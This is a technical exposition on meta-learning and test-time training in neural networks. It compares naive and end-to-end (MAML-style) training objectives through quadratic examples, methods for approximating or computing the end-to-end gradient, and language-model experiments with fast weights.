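The two starting points are the same if all tasks have equal curvature or, more generally, if a task's curvature is statistically independent of its optimum. Both formulas then reduce to the plain average of the optima. The starting points differ only when steep tasks tend to have different optima from flat ones, as in the example, where the steep task's optimum is 0 and the flat one's is 1.

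### When the choice stops mattering

The table varies the two-task example. In the last row both tasks have curvature 0.2, and everywhere else the curvatures are 0.2 and 1.

| Inner loop | Naive start | End-to-end start | Adapted loss, naive | Adapted loss, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step, $\eta = 1$ | 0.167 | 1.000 | 0.0222 | 0 |
| 1 step, $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.167 | 0.192 | 0.0390 | 0.0388 |
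| 1 step, $\eta = 0.01$ | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.0414 | 0.0414 |
| 3 steps, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.167 | 0.872 | 0.0186 | 0.0034 |
| 50 steps, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.167 | 1.000 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |
| 1 step, $\eta = 1$, equal curvatures | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |

As the learning rate shrinks, the discounts all approach 1 and the end-to-end start approaches the naive one. The best static model has a loss of 0.0417. End-to-end training improves on this, and updating from the naive start achieves about 94 per cent of that improvement at $\eta = 0.1$ and more than 99 per cent at $\eta = 0.01$. This matches what the expansion in the previous section implies for a naive objective with a single minimum.

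Charles and Konečný bound the distance between the two starting points. Let $s = (1-\eta a)^K$ be the factor by which the update shrinks a task's distance to its optimum. With one weight, a learning rate below the inverse of the largest curvature, and all optima within $C$ of some central point, the starting points differ by at most

$$2C\,\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}+s_{\min}}.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ the example has $C = 0.5$ and shrinking factors of 0.98 and 0.9, so the bound is 0.043. The actual distance is 0.025. Charles and Konečný use this result to study federated learning, in which many devices take a few steps on their own data and a server combines the results into one shared model. They measure accuracy by the unadapted loss, so they treat the shift away from the naive minimum as an error, which they accept in exchange for faster convergence.

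Taking many steps also removes the difference in loss. With 50 steps at $\eta = 0.5$, the two starting points are as far apart as in the original example, but adapting from either one reaches the optimum of every task. The difference in loss first grows, from 0.005 after one step to 0.015 after three, because the first few extra steps help the end-to-end start more.

This depends on exact gradients. If the model instead learns a task from a sample, repeated steps lead to a best fit to that sample. When the sample has fewer examples than the model has weights, there are many best fits, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches, however long it runs.

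In the example so far, the model is scored once, after its last update, but the objective that Tandon and colleagues use for text includes the loss on every prediction. Suppose a text consists of $T$ chunks that all have the same quadratic loss. The end-to-end weight of the text is then $a$ times the sum $1 + (1-\eta a)^2 + (1-\eta a)^4 + \dots$, with one term per chunk. With $\eta = 1$ and the curvatures of the example, the best starting point is 0.25 for two chunks and tends to 0.36 for long texts, well short of 1.

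The benefit is also smaller. Summed over a long text and averaged over the two kinds of text, the loss is about 0.103 from the naive start and 0.089 from the end-to-end start. Both sums level off as the text gets longer, so the difference in average loss per chunk shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, as the regret bound for convex losses suggests. A lasting advantage for end-to-end training on long texts would need something this model lacks, such as weight settings that predict equally well but update differently.

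### Many tasks with scattered optima

With only two tasks, end-to-end training can produce a model that does badly on one of them before the update but has no loss after it. In a 2020 paper, revised in 2022, Collins and colleagues study the case where there are many tasks and the model has only a limited sample from each.

Their tasks are linear regressions with $d$ weights. Each task has its own true weights and its own spread of inputs, and the model takes one step on $m$ labelled examples. They define a task as hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it, which in regression happens when the inputs vary little. If the inputs of a task have variance $\rho$ in every direction, the curvature is $\rho$, and its weight in the end-to-end average is

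$$\rho(1-\eta\rho)^2 + \frac{d+1}{m}\,\eta^2\rho^3.$$

The first term is the one-step weight from before. The second comes from the randomness of a gradient computed from $m$ examples. It matters most for easy tasks, since a noisy step no longer lands exactly on their optimum. In the two-task example, the end-to-end start falls from 1 to 0.87 with $m = 100$ and to 0.39 with $m = 10$.

Collins and colleagues then make half of the tasks hard, with curvature $\rho_H$, and half easy, with curvature $\rho_E$. The easy tasks' optima scatter around zero. The hard tasks' optima scatter around a point at distance $R$ from zero in every coordinate, with variance $r_H$. The learning rate is $1/\rho_E$, so one step solves any easy task if there is enough data.

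The ratio between the two losses follows from where each starting point sits relative to the hard tasks. End-to-end training starts at the centre of the hard optima, so its average squared distance to a hard optimum is $r_H$ per coordinate. The naive start is at $R\rho_H/(\rho_H+\rho_E)$ and misses that centre by $R\rho_E/(\rho_H+\rho_E)$, which adds the square of this amount to the average. The step shrinks both distances by the same factor. Dividing one by the other gives

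$$\frac{\text{excess loss of the naive start}}{\text{excess loss of the end-to-end start}} \approx 1 + \left(\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho_H}\right)^2\frac{R^2}{r_H} \approx 1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H},$$

where the excess loss is the adapted loss minus what each task's own best weights would achieve.

Collins and colleagues state the result in the last, simpler form, which overstates the ratio because it drops a factor between 1/4 and 1. If hard tasks have a fifth of the curvature of easy ones, the factor is 0.69, and a predicted ratio of 11 becomes 7.9. They also leave out the loss from noisy labels in the adaptation sample. This loss is the same for both starting points, so including it would bring the ratio closer to 1.

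The approximation requires

$$\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_E}\left(1-\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_E}\right)^2 \gg \frac{d}{m}.$$

The left side never exceeds 4/27, or about 0.15, so $m$ has to be much larger than $7d$ even in the best case. A language model that adapts millions of weights on a few thousand tokens is far from meeting this condition, although the paper notes that the relevant dimension can be far below $d$ if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions.

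One of the two conditions Collins and colleagues give for a large gain from end-to-end training is that the hard tasks must be much harder than the easy ones, but not so hard that they hardly affect the loss. The two-task example shows the same pattern when we vary the hard task's curvature and keep $\eta = 1$. The adapted loss of the naive start is 0.0006 at a curvature of 0.9, because one step then nearly solves both tasks, and 0.0024 at a curvature of 0.01, because the hard task's loss is then tiny everywhere. It peaks in between, at 0.0225 for a curvature of 0.24, so the value of 0.2 used above is close to the worst case for naive training.

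Hardness also depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 5, the hard task in the example would take one step, and in regression, rescaling the task's inputs could have the same effect. Collins and colleagues point out that this remedy fails when a task has both steep and flat directions, because a step large enough for the flat ones causes divergence along the steep ones.

The second condition concerns the tasks' geography, the paper's term for the positions of their optima. The hard tasks' optima must lie close together and far from the centre of the easy ones. If $R$ is zero, the two starting points are the same. If $r_H$ is large, no single starting point is good for the hard tasks, and the loss is high from both. The spread $r_H$ changes the ratio of the two losses but not their difference, which grows with $R^2$.

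Earlier work, including *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, argued that methods such as MAML help only when all the tasks' optima are close together. Collins and colleagues reply that naive training would also do well in that case. MAML helps when the hard tasks resemble each other, and the easy ones can be anywhere a single step can handle.

Four environments illustrate the conditions, each a random collection of regression tasks with ten weights. In the first, all tasks are equally hard. In the second and third, the tasks differ in hardness, but either $R$ is small or $r_H$ is large. Only the fourth meets both conditions, with closely packed hard tasks far from the easy ones. There, the naive start has about three times the excess loss of the end-to-end start. The end-to-end start has a smaller advantage in the other three.

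### Reweighting the naive objective

If end-to-end training on quadratic losses amounts to giving hard tasks more weight, a developer could try weighting them directly and skip the inner loop. Collins and colleagues tested this on ten-dimensional regressions with curvatures of 0.1 and 1. The optima of the hard tasks were scattered around 2 in every coordinate and those of the easy tasks around 0, both with variance 1. For each method, the table gives the average coordinate of the starting point it found and the error after adaptation.

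| Training | Average coordinate | Error after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Naive, hard tasks weighted 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Naive, hard tasks weighted 5 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Naive, hard tasks weighted 10 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| MAML | 1.58 | 0.26 |

The formulas reproduce the first and last starting points. They give $0.1\times 2/1.1 = 0.18$ for naive training, and 1.57 for MAML if the inner step uses 500 examples and a learning rate of 1. The paper lists 25 examples for the inner step and 500 for the outer one, which would put MAML's start at 0.31, so it probably swaps the two numbers. With 500 inner examples, matching MAML by reweighting would take a weight of about 37 to 1.

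The plain naive start has three times the error of MAML. The simple formula $1 + R^2/r_H$ gives 5 here rather than 3, so it's a rough guide even in a setting close to its assumptions.

Reweighting avoids the computation of the inner loop but requires knowing how hard each task is. That is simple when the experimenter chose the curvatures. But for a deep network, the curvature on a given text changes as the weights change, and one number per text can't describe a task whose loss is steep in some directions and flat in others.

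### Networks and images

Collins and colleagues prove a weaker result for a network with one trained layer of neurons and a fixed output layer. Each of the two tasks is defined by a target network of the same shape, which produces the correct outputs. At a stationary point of the naive objective, where its gradient is zero, the gradients of the two tasks cancel, so they are equally large. At a stationary point of the end-to-end objective, the hard task's gradient is smaller than the easy task's, up to terms of order $\eta^2$, provided that the easy task's loss has greater curvature in every direction than the hard task's loss has in any direction. A smaller gradient suggests, but does not prove, that the starting point suits the hard task better. The theorem covers only stationary points close to both target networks, so the two tasks must be fairly similar.

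They also plotted the losses for a single neuron with two inputs and four tasks, using 250 examples for adaptation. When all four tasks were equally hard, the two starting points were identical. When one task had inputs with half the variance of the others, MAML's starting point was closer to that task's target and gave a clearly lower loss after adaptation.

The image experiments use a five-layer convolutional network. The first uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each task is to tell five characters apart after a single gradient step on one labelled image of each. Easy tasks mix characters from five alphabets, while hard tasks take all five from one alphabet, where they look more alike. To vary the spread of the hard tasks, the experimenters used either five hard alphabets for training and five for testing, or only Sanskrit for training and Bengali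 for testing.

The second experiment used FS-CIFAR100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The easy tasks had two classes with 50 labelled images per class, and the hard tasks had 20 classes with five images per class. (The paper's main text gives ten and one, which its appendix corrects.) The share of hard tasks in training varied. The table gives accuracy in per cent after adaptation, on characters and classes that were not in the training data.

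| Training tasks | Easy, naive | Easy, MAML | Hard, naive | Hard, MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, five hard alphabets | 57.8 | 98.0 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| Omniglot, one hard alphabet | 55.8 | 98.1 | 45.8 | 95.4 |
| FS-CIFAR100, 99% hard | 74.8 | 84.6 | 9.5 | 21.7 |
| FS-CIFAR100, 50% hard | 76.5 | 84.3 | 8.6 | 17.9 |
| FS-CIFAR100, 1% hard | 76.9 | 85.0 | 8.2 | 11.8 |

The difference between the two Omniglot rows fits the theory well. When the hard tasks were more alike, MAML's accuracy on them rose by 14 points, while the accuracy of naive training hardly changed. On the photographs, MAML's advantage on hard tasks fell from 12 points to under 4 as hard tasks became rare in training.

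The results on easy tasks fit the regression theory less well. In the theory, the naive start does well on easy tasks and loses on hard ones, but on Omniglot it trails MAML by about 40 points even on easy tasks. Using ten labelled images per character instead of one raised its accuracy only to 67 or 68 per cent. On the photographs, when hard tasks made up 99 per cent of training, the gap was only slightly smaller on easy tasks (10 points) than on hard ones (12 points).

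A likely reason is that the naive network uses the same five outputs for every Omniglot task. Each output stands for different characters in different tasks, and a network that doesn't adapt during training can't learn which character it stands for in each one. This handicap is unrelated to curvature. Collins and colleagues cite several studies in which static training with a separate output for every class produced features as useful as MAML's for learning new classes from a few images.

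## Computing the end-to-end gradient and its cheaper substitutes

For quadratic losses, the best starting point $W_0$ has a formula. For a neural network, the outer loop has to search for it, and each step of the search requires the gradient of the adapted loss with respect to $W_0$. Computing this gradient exactly means differentiating through every test-time update. Methods that use less computation either approximate the gradient or change the updates so that the exact gradient is easier to compute.

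### Differentiating through an update

Suppose the model takes one gradient step on a loss $\ell_1$ and then makes a prediction with loss $\ell_2$. The adapted loss is $\ell_2(W_1)$, where $W_1 = W_0 - \eta\nabla\ell_1(W_0)$. A small change to $W_0$ moves $W_1$ directly, and it also changes the gradient that the update uses. The matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_1$, the Hessian $H_1$, gives the rate of that second change. By the chain rule,

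$$\nabla_{W_0}\,\ell_2(W_1) = (I - \eta H_1)\,\nabla\ell_2(W_1).$$

The two-weight red-and-blue model illustrates the effect of the extra factor $I - H_1$. The weights start at $(u,v) = (0,2)$, the learning rate is 1, and each text has two words, which are equally likely to be both *blue* or both *red*. After the first *blue*, the weights are $(1,2)$, and the gradient of the second word's loss at those weights is $(-0.238, -0.119)$. The Hessian $H_1$ of the first word's loss has rows $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0)$, so multiplying the gradient by $I - H_1$ gives $(-0.060, -0.238)$. For an all-*red* text, the first entry changes sign and the second stays the same. Averaged over texts, the gradient is zero for $u$ and $-0.238$ for $v$, so the outer loop raises $v$, which makes the next inner update larger. The naive gradient for $v$ is exactly zero because $u = 0$ at the starting point.

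With many updates the factors multiply. Let $t$ count updates, one per chunk of text, and let $H_s$ be the Hessian of $\ell_s$ at $W_{s-1}$. Then

$$\nabla_{W_0}\,\ell_t(W_{t-1}) = (I-\eta H_1)(I-\eta H_2)\cdots(I-\eta H_{t-1})\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

One backward sweep handles all the losses of a text together. Write $r_t$ for the gradient, with respect to $W_{t-1}$, of the summed loss from chunk $t$ to the end. Starting from $r_{T+1} = 0$,

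$$r_t = \nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1}) + (I - \eta H_t)\,r_{t+1},$$

and $r_1/T$ is the end-to-end gradient. The slow weights get a gradient from the same sweep. They affect the loss through each prediction and also through each update, since they help to determine the gradient that the update follows.

### The price in compute and memory

The sweep never forms the Hessian $H_t$, because it needs only the product $H_t r_{t+1}$. The version of Tandon and colleagues' model with 760 million weights has 88 million fast weights, so its Hessian would have nearly eight quadrillion entries. The product equals the gradient of the scalar $\nabla\ell_t(W)\cdot r_{t+1}$ with $r_{t+1}$ held fixed, so automatic differentiation software can compute it by differentiating the gradient computation once more. This takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient.

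Memory is the harder problem. The inner loop produces the successive versions of the weights in order, but the backward sweep uses them in reverse, so by default the software keeps every version. For a text of 128,000 tokens with one update per 1,000 tokens, that means storing about 128 copies of the fast weights. For the same model, this is about 11 billion numbers for a single text, or about 15 times the size of the model.

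Checkpointing through time saves some of the copies and recomputes the rest. With 128 updates, keeping every eleventh copy leaves about a dozen in memory, plus about eleven for the segment the backward sweep is working on, and requires running the inner loop roughly once more. A recursive scheme saves the state halfway, then processes the second half and then the first half in the same way. For the same 128 updates, it needs about seven saved copies and about three and a half runs of the inner loop. Its memory and its recomputation per update both grow with the logarithm of the number of updates.

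Tandon and colleagues timed their training method on an Nvidia H200 chip. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it took 3.4 times as long as training a Transformer with full attention. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it was 1.2 times faster, because full attention needs more computation per token as texts grow. Speed on short texts matters more to total training time, since pre-training uses short texts and the later fine-tuning on long texts uses only 5 per cent as many tokens.

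The number of arithmetic operations per token stayed constant as texts grew, but the time per token rose between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The researchers attribute this to having to increase checkpointing by a factor of $\log T$. They also could not use FlashAttention, the fast attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library, because it doesn't support gradients of gradients. The end-to-end gradient needs that support even though the attention weights are frozen at test time, because the inner loop's gradients pass back through attention layers to reach the MLPs. A custom routine might remove much of the slowdown, but they leave that to future work.

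The product of factors can also make training unstable. If each update multiplies the gradient in some direction by 1.1, 127 updates multiply it by about 180,000. This happens where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$ by enough, or is negative enough, as it can be in a deep network. Tandon and colleagues found that updating the attention, normalisation or embedding layers in the inner loop destabilised the outer loop, so they update only MLPs. They don't identify the cause, but it could plausibly be this kind of gradient growth.

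### Dropping the second derivatives

First-order MAML replaces each factor $I - \eta H_t$ with the identity, as if each update added a constant to the weights. The outer loop runs the updates, computes the gradient at the adapted weights, and uses that gradient unchanged to update $W_0$. This requires no second derivatives, and it requires no saved copies because the method can add up the gradients as it processes the text. *TMAML* (2026) uses this method to train a forecasting model for time series with little history.

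Reptile doesn't even compute a separate outer gradient, since it only moves $W_0$ part of the way towards the weights it reaches on a task. With a single step,

$$W_0 - W_1 = \eta\,\nabla\ell(W_0),$$

and the average of this over tasks is $\eta$ times the naive gradient. Reptile with one inner step is therefore naive training, as Nichol and colleagues point out. From the second step on, the method computes its gradients at weights that have already moved, and

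$$\nabla\ell_2(W_1) \approx \nabla\ell_2(W_0) - \eta H_2\nabla\ell_1(W_0).$$

Information about the second derivatives thus enters without anyone computing them.

On text, the two methods give the same direction. The end-to-end objective scores every chunk before the model updates on it, so the first-order gradient is the average of $\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$ over the $T$ chunks. The model has already used these same gradients for its updates, and their sum is $(W_0 - W_T)/\eta$. A developer could therefore get the first-order direction for the fast weights by subtracting the final weights from the initial ones.

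Nichol and colleagues calculated, for small steps, how strongly each method favours agreement between gradients relative to low loss before adaptation. In MAML's usual setting, where only the last prediction counts, first-order MAML gives agreement half the weight that full MAML does, and Reptile gives it a quarter. On text, where every prediction counts, first-order MAML and Reptile share a direction, which gives agreement half the weight that the exact gradient does. In the two-weight example, the first-order gradient for $v$ is $-0.119$, also half the exact gradient of $-0.238$. The first-order gradient therefore still favours the better of two starting points that the naive objective treats as equal, but less strongly than the exact gradient does.

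For the quadratic losses of the previous section, first-order MAML minimises the geometric mean of each task's unadapted and adapted loss, averaged over tasks, as long as the steps don't overshoot. For general networks, it may not minimise any objective, because the derivative of its update direction contains a product of two different Hessians. This product is usually not symmetric, whereas the second-derivative matrix of a function always is. First-order training can then settle at a point that minimises neither the unadapted nor the adapted loss.

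The first-order approximation has worked well in experiments on small tasks. In the original MAML paper, its accuracy was within one percentage point of full MAML's on photographs from five unfamiliar classes, with either one or five labelled examples of each. Finn and colleagues suggested that networks with rectified linear units have second derivatives close to zero because they are linear over large regions. But these experiments used only a few updates, and the dropped factors could matter more over a hundred.

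Liu and Liu accept the first-order gradient so that they can update the model after every token. In their method, GradLev, an auxiliary network predicts the gradient signals for all tokens at once, so the model can apply them in parallel. A penalty trains these predictions to match the signals the model then computes. If the match is exact and the update coefficients are fixed, training yields the first-order MAML gradient. On a model with 300 million weights that updates only its last MLP, the loss was 2.5707, compared with 2.5726 for updates every 256 tokens and 2.5733 for a static model. Because these gains are small and no run used the exact gradient, the results don't show how much the approximation worsened the loss.

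### Looking only a few steps ahead

Truncated unrolling keeps some of the factors. In one version, the inner loop takes fewer steps in training than it will at test time, and the outer loop differentiates through all of them. In another, training runs the whole inner loop but splits it into segments and passes no gradient between them. Learning rates and slow weights are used in every segment, so they still receive gradient from the whole text. The starting point is used directly only in the first segment, so with a strict cut it receives gradient only from the opening of the text. To avoid this, training can pass the gradient unchanged through the updates that were cut, as first-order MAML does.

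Training with a shorter loop minimizes the adapted loss over a short horizon, and the starting point that minimizes it can be wrong for a long horizon. In the two-task example with a learning rate of 1, the best starting point is close to 0.36 for long texts, but for a text of one chunk it is 0.167, the same as in naive training. Truncating the loop therefore moves the result back towards naive training in this example.

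The effect on learning rates is larger. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that choosing a learning rate to minimise the loss a few steps ahead favours steps that are too small. For example, a loss might have two directions. The steep one has curvature 1 and starts at its optimum, but its gradients carry random noise with variance 1. The flat one has curvature 0.01, no noise, and a starting distance of 10. Any step immediately adds noise to the steep direction, while the flat direction improves slowly. The best learning rate is about 0.01 for a single step and about 0.18 for a thousand steps. After a thousand steps, the expected loss is 0.06 with a rate of 0.18 and 0.41 with a rate of 0.01.

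Wu and colleagues analysed such noisy quadratics and then tuned learning rates for neural networks. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, the tuned rates were several orders of magnitude too small. This result is directly relevant to test-time training when the outer loop learns the update's coefficients, as in GradLev. Tandon and colleagues fix the inner learning rate, but their horizon grows from about eight updates in pre-training to about 128 on the longest fine-tuning texts. During fine-tuning, the starting point can adjust to the longer loop.

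### Forgetting the path

Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, avoid the chain of factors by changing what the inner loop computes. It now finds the weights $W^*$ that minimise

$$\ell_{\text{in}}(W) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W - W_0\|^2,$$

where the second term keeps the solution near the start. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla\ell_{\text{in}}(W^*) + \lambda(W^* - W_0) = 0$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $W_0$ shows how $W^*$ moves when the starting point does, and the outer gradient becomes

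$$\Big(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}H\Big)^{-1}\nabla\ell_{\text{out}}(W^*),$$

with $H$ the Hessian of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ at $W^*$. An iterative solver finds the result from Hessian-vector products alone. Since the formula involves only the end point, memory doesn't grow with the number of steps, and the inner loop can use any optimiser.

This is the exact end-to-end gradient for a model that solves the penalised problem at test time, and its accuracy depends on how well the inner loop and the solver converge. If the deployed model takes three plain gradient steps instead, the gradient used in training is for the wrong procedure. The method suits tasks with a fixed set of examples better than text, where the model takes one step per chunk and moves on, so there is no single minimum to differentiate.

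### From naive to end-to-end

The table compares these methods on the two-task quadratic example, with three steps at a learning rate of 0.5. Each method converges to a weighted average of the two optima. The table lists the weight each method gives a task of curvature $a$, the resulting starting point, and the loss after the three steps. The truncated method differentiates exactly through the last step and treats the earlier steps as first-order MAML does.

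| Training method | Weight of a task | Starting point | Adapted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, or Reptile with one step | $a$ | 0.167 | 0.0186 |
| Reptile with three steps | $1-(1-\eta a)^3$ | 0.236 | 0.0157 |
| Implicit gradient, $\lambda = 2/3$ | $a\lambda^2/(\lambda+a)^2$ | 0.425 | 0.0095 |
| First-order MAML | $a(1-\eta a)^3$ | 0.538 | 0.0068 |
| Truncated to the last step | $a(1-\eta a)^4$ | 0.677 | 0.0046 |
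| End-to-end | $a(1-\eta a)^6$ | 0.872 | 0.0034 |

First-order MAML captures about three quarters of the improvement over naive training. Reptile captures less than a fifth, and more steps would not bring it to the end-to-end result, because its weights become equal for all tasks and its starting point approaches 0.5, the unweighted mean of the optima. The implicit method's loss depends on $\lambda$. The table uses $1/(3\eta)$, a natural match for three steps, but a smaller $\lambda$ would bring the loss close to the end-to-end one. At the table's value, the implicit method does worse than first-order MAML, even though it computes an exact gradient for a slightly different inner loop and first-order MAML only approximates the gradient for the actual one.

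### Updates that are cheap to match

Designers can avoid approximating the gradient by choosing a test-time procedure that is easy to simulate in training. The objective is still the loss after adaptation, but the model adapts in a simpler way.

The simplest change is to use larger chunks. Updating once per 1,000 tokens instead of once per token divides the number of factors by 1,000, but the model learns later. Tandon and colleagues found that chunks longer than 1,000 tokens clearly hurt the loss, while shorter ones used the hardware so inefficiently and were so unstable that experiments became difficult. Another option is to use fewer fast weights. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* updates only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, so each saved copy is small.

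Several 2026 methods keep the large chunk and try to recover what is lost by using it. They add layers whose fast weights learn to map one internal representation to another, so each layer has its own loss, while the outer loop trains the whole network on next-token prediction. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang et al., 2026) established the large-chunk version, which computes all gradients at the weights from the start of the chunk and updates once at its end. This version also averages the momentum factors, which set how long past gradients influence the updates, into one number per chunk.

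*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) removes that averaging. In its method, E²-TTT, every token $t$ has its own learning rate $\eta_t$, momentum factor $\beta_t$ and decay factor $\gamma_t$, and the updates follow

$$M_t = \beta_t M_{t-1} + \eta_t G_t, \qquad W_t = \gamma_t W_{t-1} + M_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the negative gradient for token $t$. Run one by one, these updates would be slow. But each $G_t$ depends only on the weights at the start of the chunk, and the coefficients are plain numbers that don't depend on the fast weights. Unrolling the recurrence therefore gives the weights at the end as a sum of the starting weights, the starting momentum and the gradients, each with a coefficient computable in parallel. Over 128 chunks of 512 tokens, the result differed from the step-by-step calculation by less than two parts in a million.

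E²-TTT exactly reproduces a token-by-token update in which every gradient is computed at the weights from the start of the chunk, whereas a fully token-by-token learner would recompute each gradient at the latest weights. Increasing the chunk size from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25.0 to 26.2 on one benchmark and from 25.5 to 25.6 on another.

In a controlled test with 1.3 billion weights, E²-TTT trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens retrieved a passkey hidden in 8,000 tokens 95.4 per cent of the time. With the individual momentum and decay factors averaged over each chunk, the success rate was 6.8 per cent, no better than with the attention window alone. The averaged version still had slightly lower perplexity, so comparing average loss alone would not have revealed the advantage of the exact schedule.

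*Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) speeds up training by avoiding nested differentiation. It uses handwritten rules for the backward computation of each basic operation in the fast-weight network, so the inner gradient becomes an ordinary part of the forward pass, which the outer loop differentiates once. The PyTorch compiler can optimise this version, but it couldn't optimise the paper's nested version. The handwritten rules ran 1.65 times as fast for a linear layer and 2.6 times as fast for normalisation. With chunks of 256 tokens, whole models with 160 million weights trained 2.2 to 3.3 times as fast as with the official code for earlier layers of this kind. These tests didn't include full attention, so their results can't be compared with the factor of 3.4.

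Their experiments also bear on stability. For a linear memory with a squared-error loss, each update multiplies the old weights by $I - \eta H$, the same factor that appears in the end-to-end gradient. Setting the learning rate near 1 at the start of training made this factor too large in some directions, and the smaller model ended with a loss of 3.60. Starting near 0.001 reduced the loss to 3.20. With the better settings, a memory with two linear layers had a loss of 3.13, compared with 3.04 for one layer. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the many pairs of matrices that have the same product but update differently, so the outer loop has to find a good pair as well as a good product. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the weights $u$ and $v$.

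### Starting from a trained model

Tandon and colleagues propose, but did not test, starting the outer loop from an ordinary pre-trained Transformer instead of random weights, so that only the last part of training is end-to-end. If that part used 5 per cent of the tokens and took 3.4 times as long per token, the whole run would take 12 per cent longer, compared with 240 per cent longer if all of it were end-to-end.

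A naively trained model could be a bad starting point for end-to-end training. In the two-weight example, naive training may stop at $(0,0)$, where the end-to-end gradient is also zero, so further training would not change the weights. Large networks are unlikely to get stuck so completely, but how well the second stage works has to be tested by experiment.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, converted existing language models in this way. An MLP in such a model ends with a matrix that maps its intermediate activations to its output. They make this matrix the fast weights and leave the rest of the network as it is, so no new layer has to replace attention. After each chunk, the matrix changes by

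$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\hat V^{\top} Z,$$

where $Z$ holds the chunk's intermediate activations and $\hat V$ holds targets that a small trained component computes from the embeddings of upcoming tokens in the chunk.

This rule is a gradient step on a loss that is linear in $W$, so the Hessian with respect to the layer's own fast weights is zero and the factor $I - \eta H$ is the identity. Dropping that factor therefore introduces no error. The outer loop still has to differentiate through $Z$ and $\hat V$, but ordinary backpropagation does that without nested gradients. Each chunk's change to $W$ also doesn't depend on the current $W$, so a layer can compute all the changes in parallel, and a running sum of them gives exactly the same weights for each chunk as the sequential procedure.

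Feng and colleagues took Qwen3-4B-Base, a released model with 4 billion weights, and trained it further with these updates switched on, first on about 20 billion tokens in texts of up to 32,000 and then on about 15 billion in texts of up to 128,000. The control was the same model with the same further training and no updates. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and reasoning over long texts, accuracy in per cent was:

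| Text length in tokens | 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static control | 96.6 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 41.7 |
| In-place updates | 96.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 43.9 |

The same conversion improved an 8-billion-weight LLaMA model by 2.1 points and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model by 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens. The outer loop can therefore start from pre-trained weights, at least with this simple update. But the control never updates its weights at test time, so the gains combine the benefit of updating with the benefit of training for it. Separating the two requires a model that is trained as a static model but updated at test time.

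## The direct comparison in language models

Tandon and colleagues tested a model trained as a static model and then updated at test time, but only in a small experiment. They did not include it in their large runs, so the argument for end-to-end training depends on the small experiment more than its size would suggest.

### A model without attention

The small experiment uses the toy model, which consists of two Transformer blocks without attention layers and sees only the latest token. Tandon and colleagues trained it on texts of 128 tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They measured the test loss at each position, averaged over many texts.

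Without updates at test time, the network can only learn which tokens tend to follow which. Updating it after every token made it only slightly better. Training it end-to-end for those updates brought its loss almost down to that of a two-block Transformer with full attention. The loss also kept falling as the text went on, so the weights were carrying information forward.

The naive model is in effect the static network with updates added at test time. It has the same layers, training text and update rule as the end-to-end model, so the difference in their losses comes from the training objective. Changing the objective affected the loss far more than adding updates to the static network did.

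As in the two-weight red-and-blue model, minimising the unadapted loss doesn't favour weights whose gradient steps store something useful. If its weights update badly, a network with no other memory gets almost no benefit from the context. A model with attention can still use the context in another way, so the gap here is probably close to the largest one would see in practice.

Using the same inner learning rate for both methods could also inflate the gap, because a static network may need a different rate from one trained to be updated at test time. The published recipe does not give the inner learning rate. It describes a search for each method's best learning rate between 0.002 and 0.006, but this looks like a range for the outer loop.

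The end-to-end model did worse with one update per 16 tokens than with one update per token. With the longer chunks, each prediction for tokens 17 to 32 uses only the previous token and weights updated on tokens 1 to 16. The predictions of tokens 17 and 18 miss none of the earlier tokens, but the prediction of token 32 misses tokens 17 to 30. The loss therefore rises within each chunk. The next update is also worse, because it follows the gradients of predictions that lacked this context.

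Sliding-window attention supplies the missing tokens. In the large runs, a passage stays in the window for about 7,000 tokens after the weights have learned from it. Nothing leaves the window during the first 8,000 tokens of a text, so the updates can only add to the information already available through attention.

### An earlier test with attention

Three years earlier, Clark, Guu and colleagues ran the same control on Transformers with attention in *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (2022). They added one fast-weight layer, a small MLP, after the last attention layer. The model first runs this layer with its starting weights and records the gradient of the loss at every position. It then runs the layer again to make its predictions, correcting the weights at each position by the gradients from all earlier positions.

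The layer doesn't need to store a corrected matrix. If a weight matrix $W$ has input $v_i$ and output $o_i$ at position $i$, the gradient for $W$ is the outer product of $v_i$ and the gradient with respect to $o_i$. The corrected output at position $t$ is therefore

$$o'_t = v'_t W - \alpha\sum_{i<t}(v'_t\cdot v_i)\,\nabla_{o_i}\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of the prediction made at position $i$, $\alpha$ is a learned step size, and the primes mark the second run. The sum is a form of attention. It compares the current input with earlier inputs and applies the corrections that would have helped at similar positions. Since all the gradients come from the starting weights, the outer loop needs second derivatives but not the chain of factors that grows with the text.

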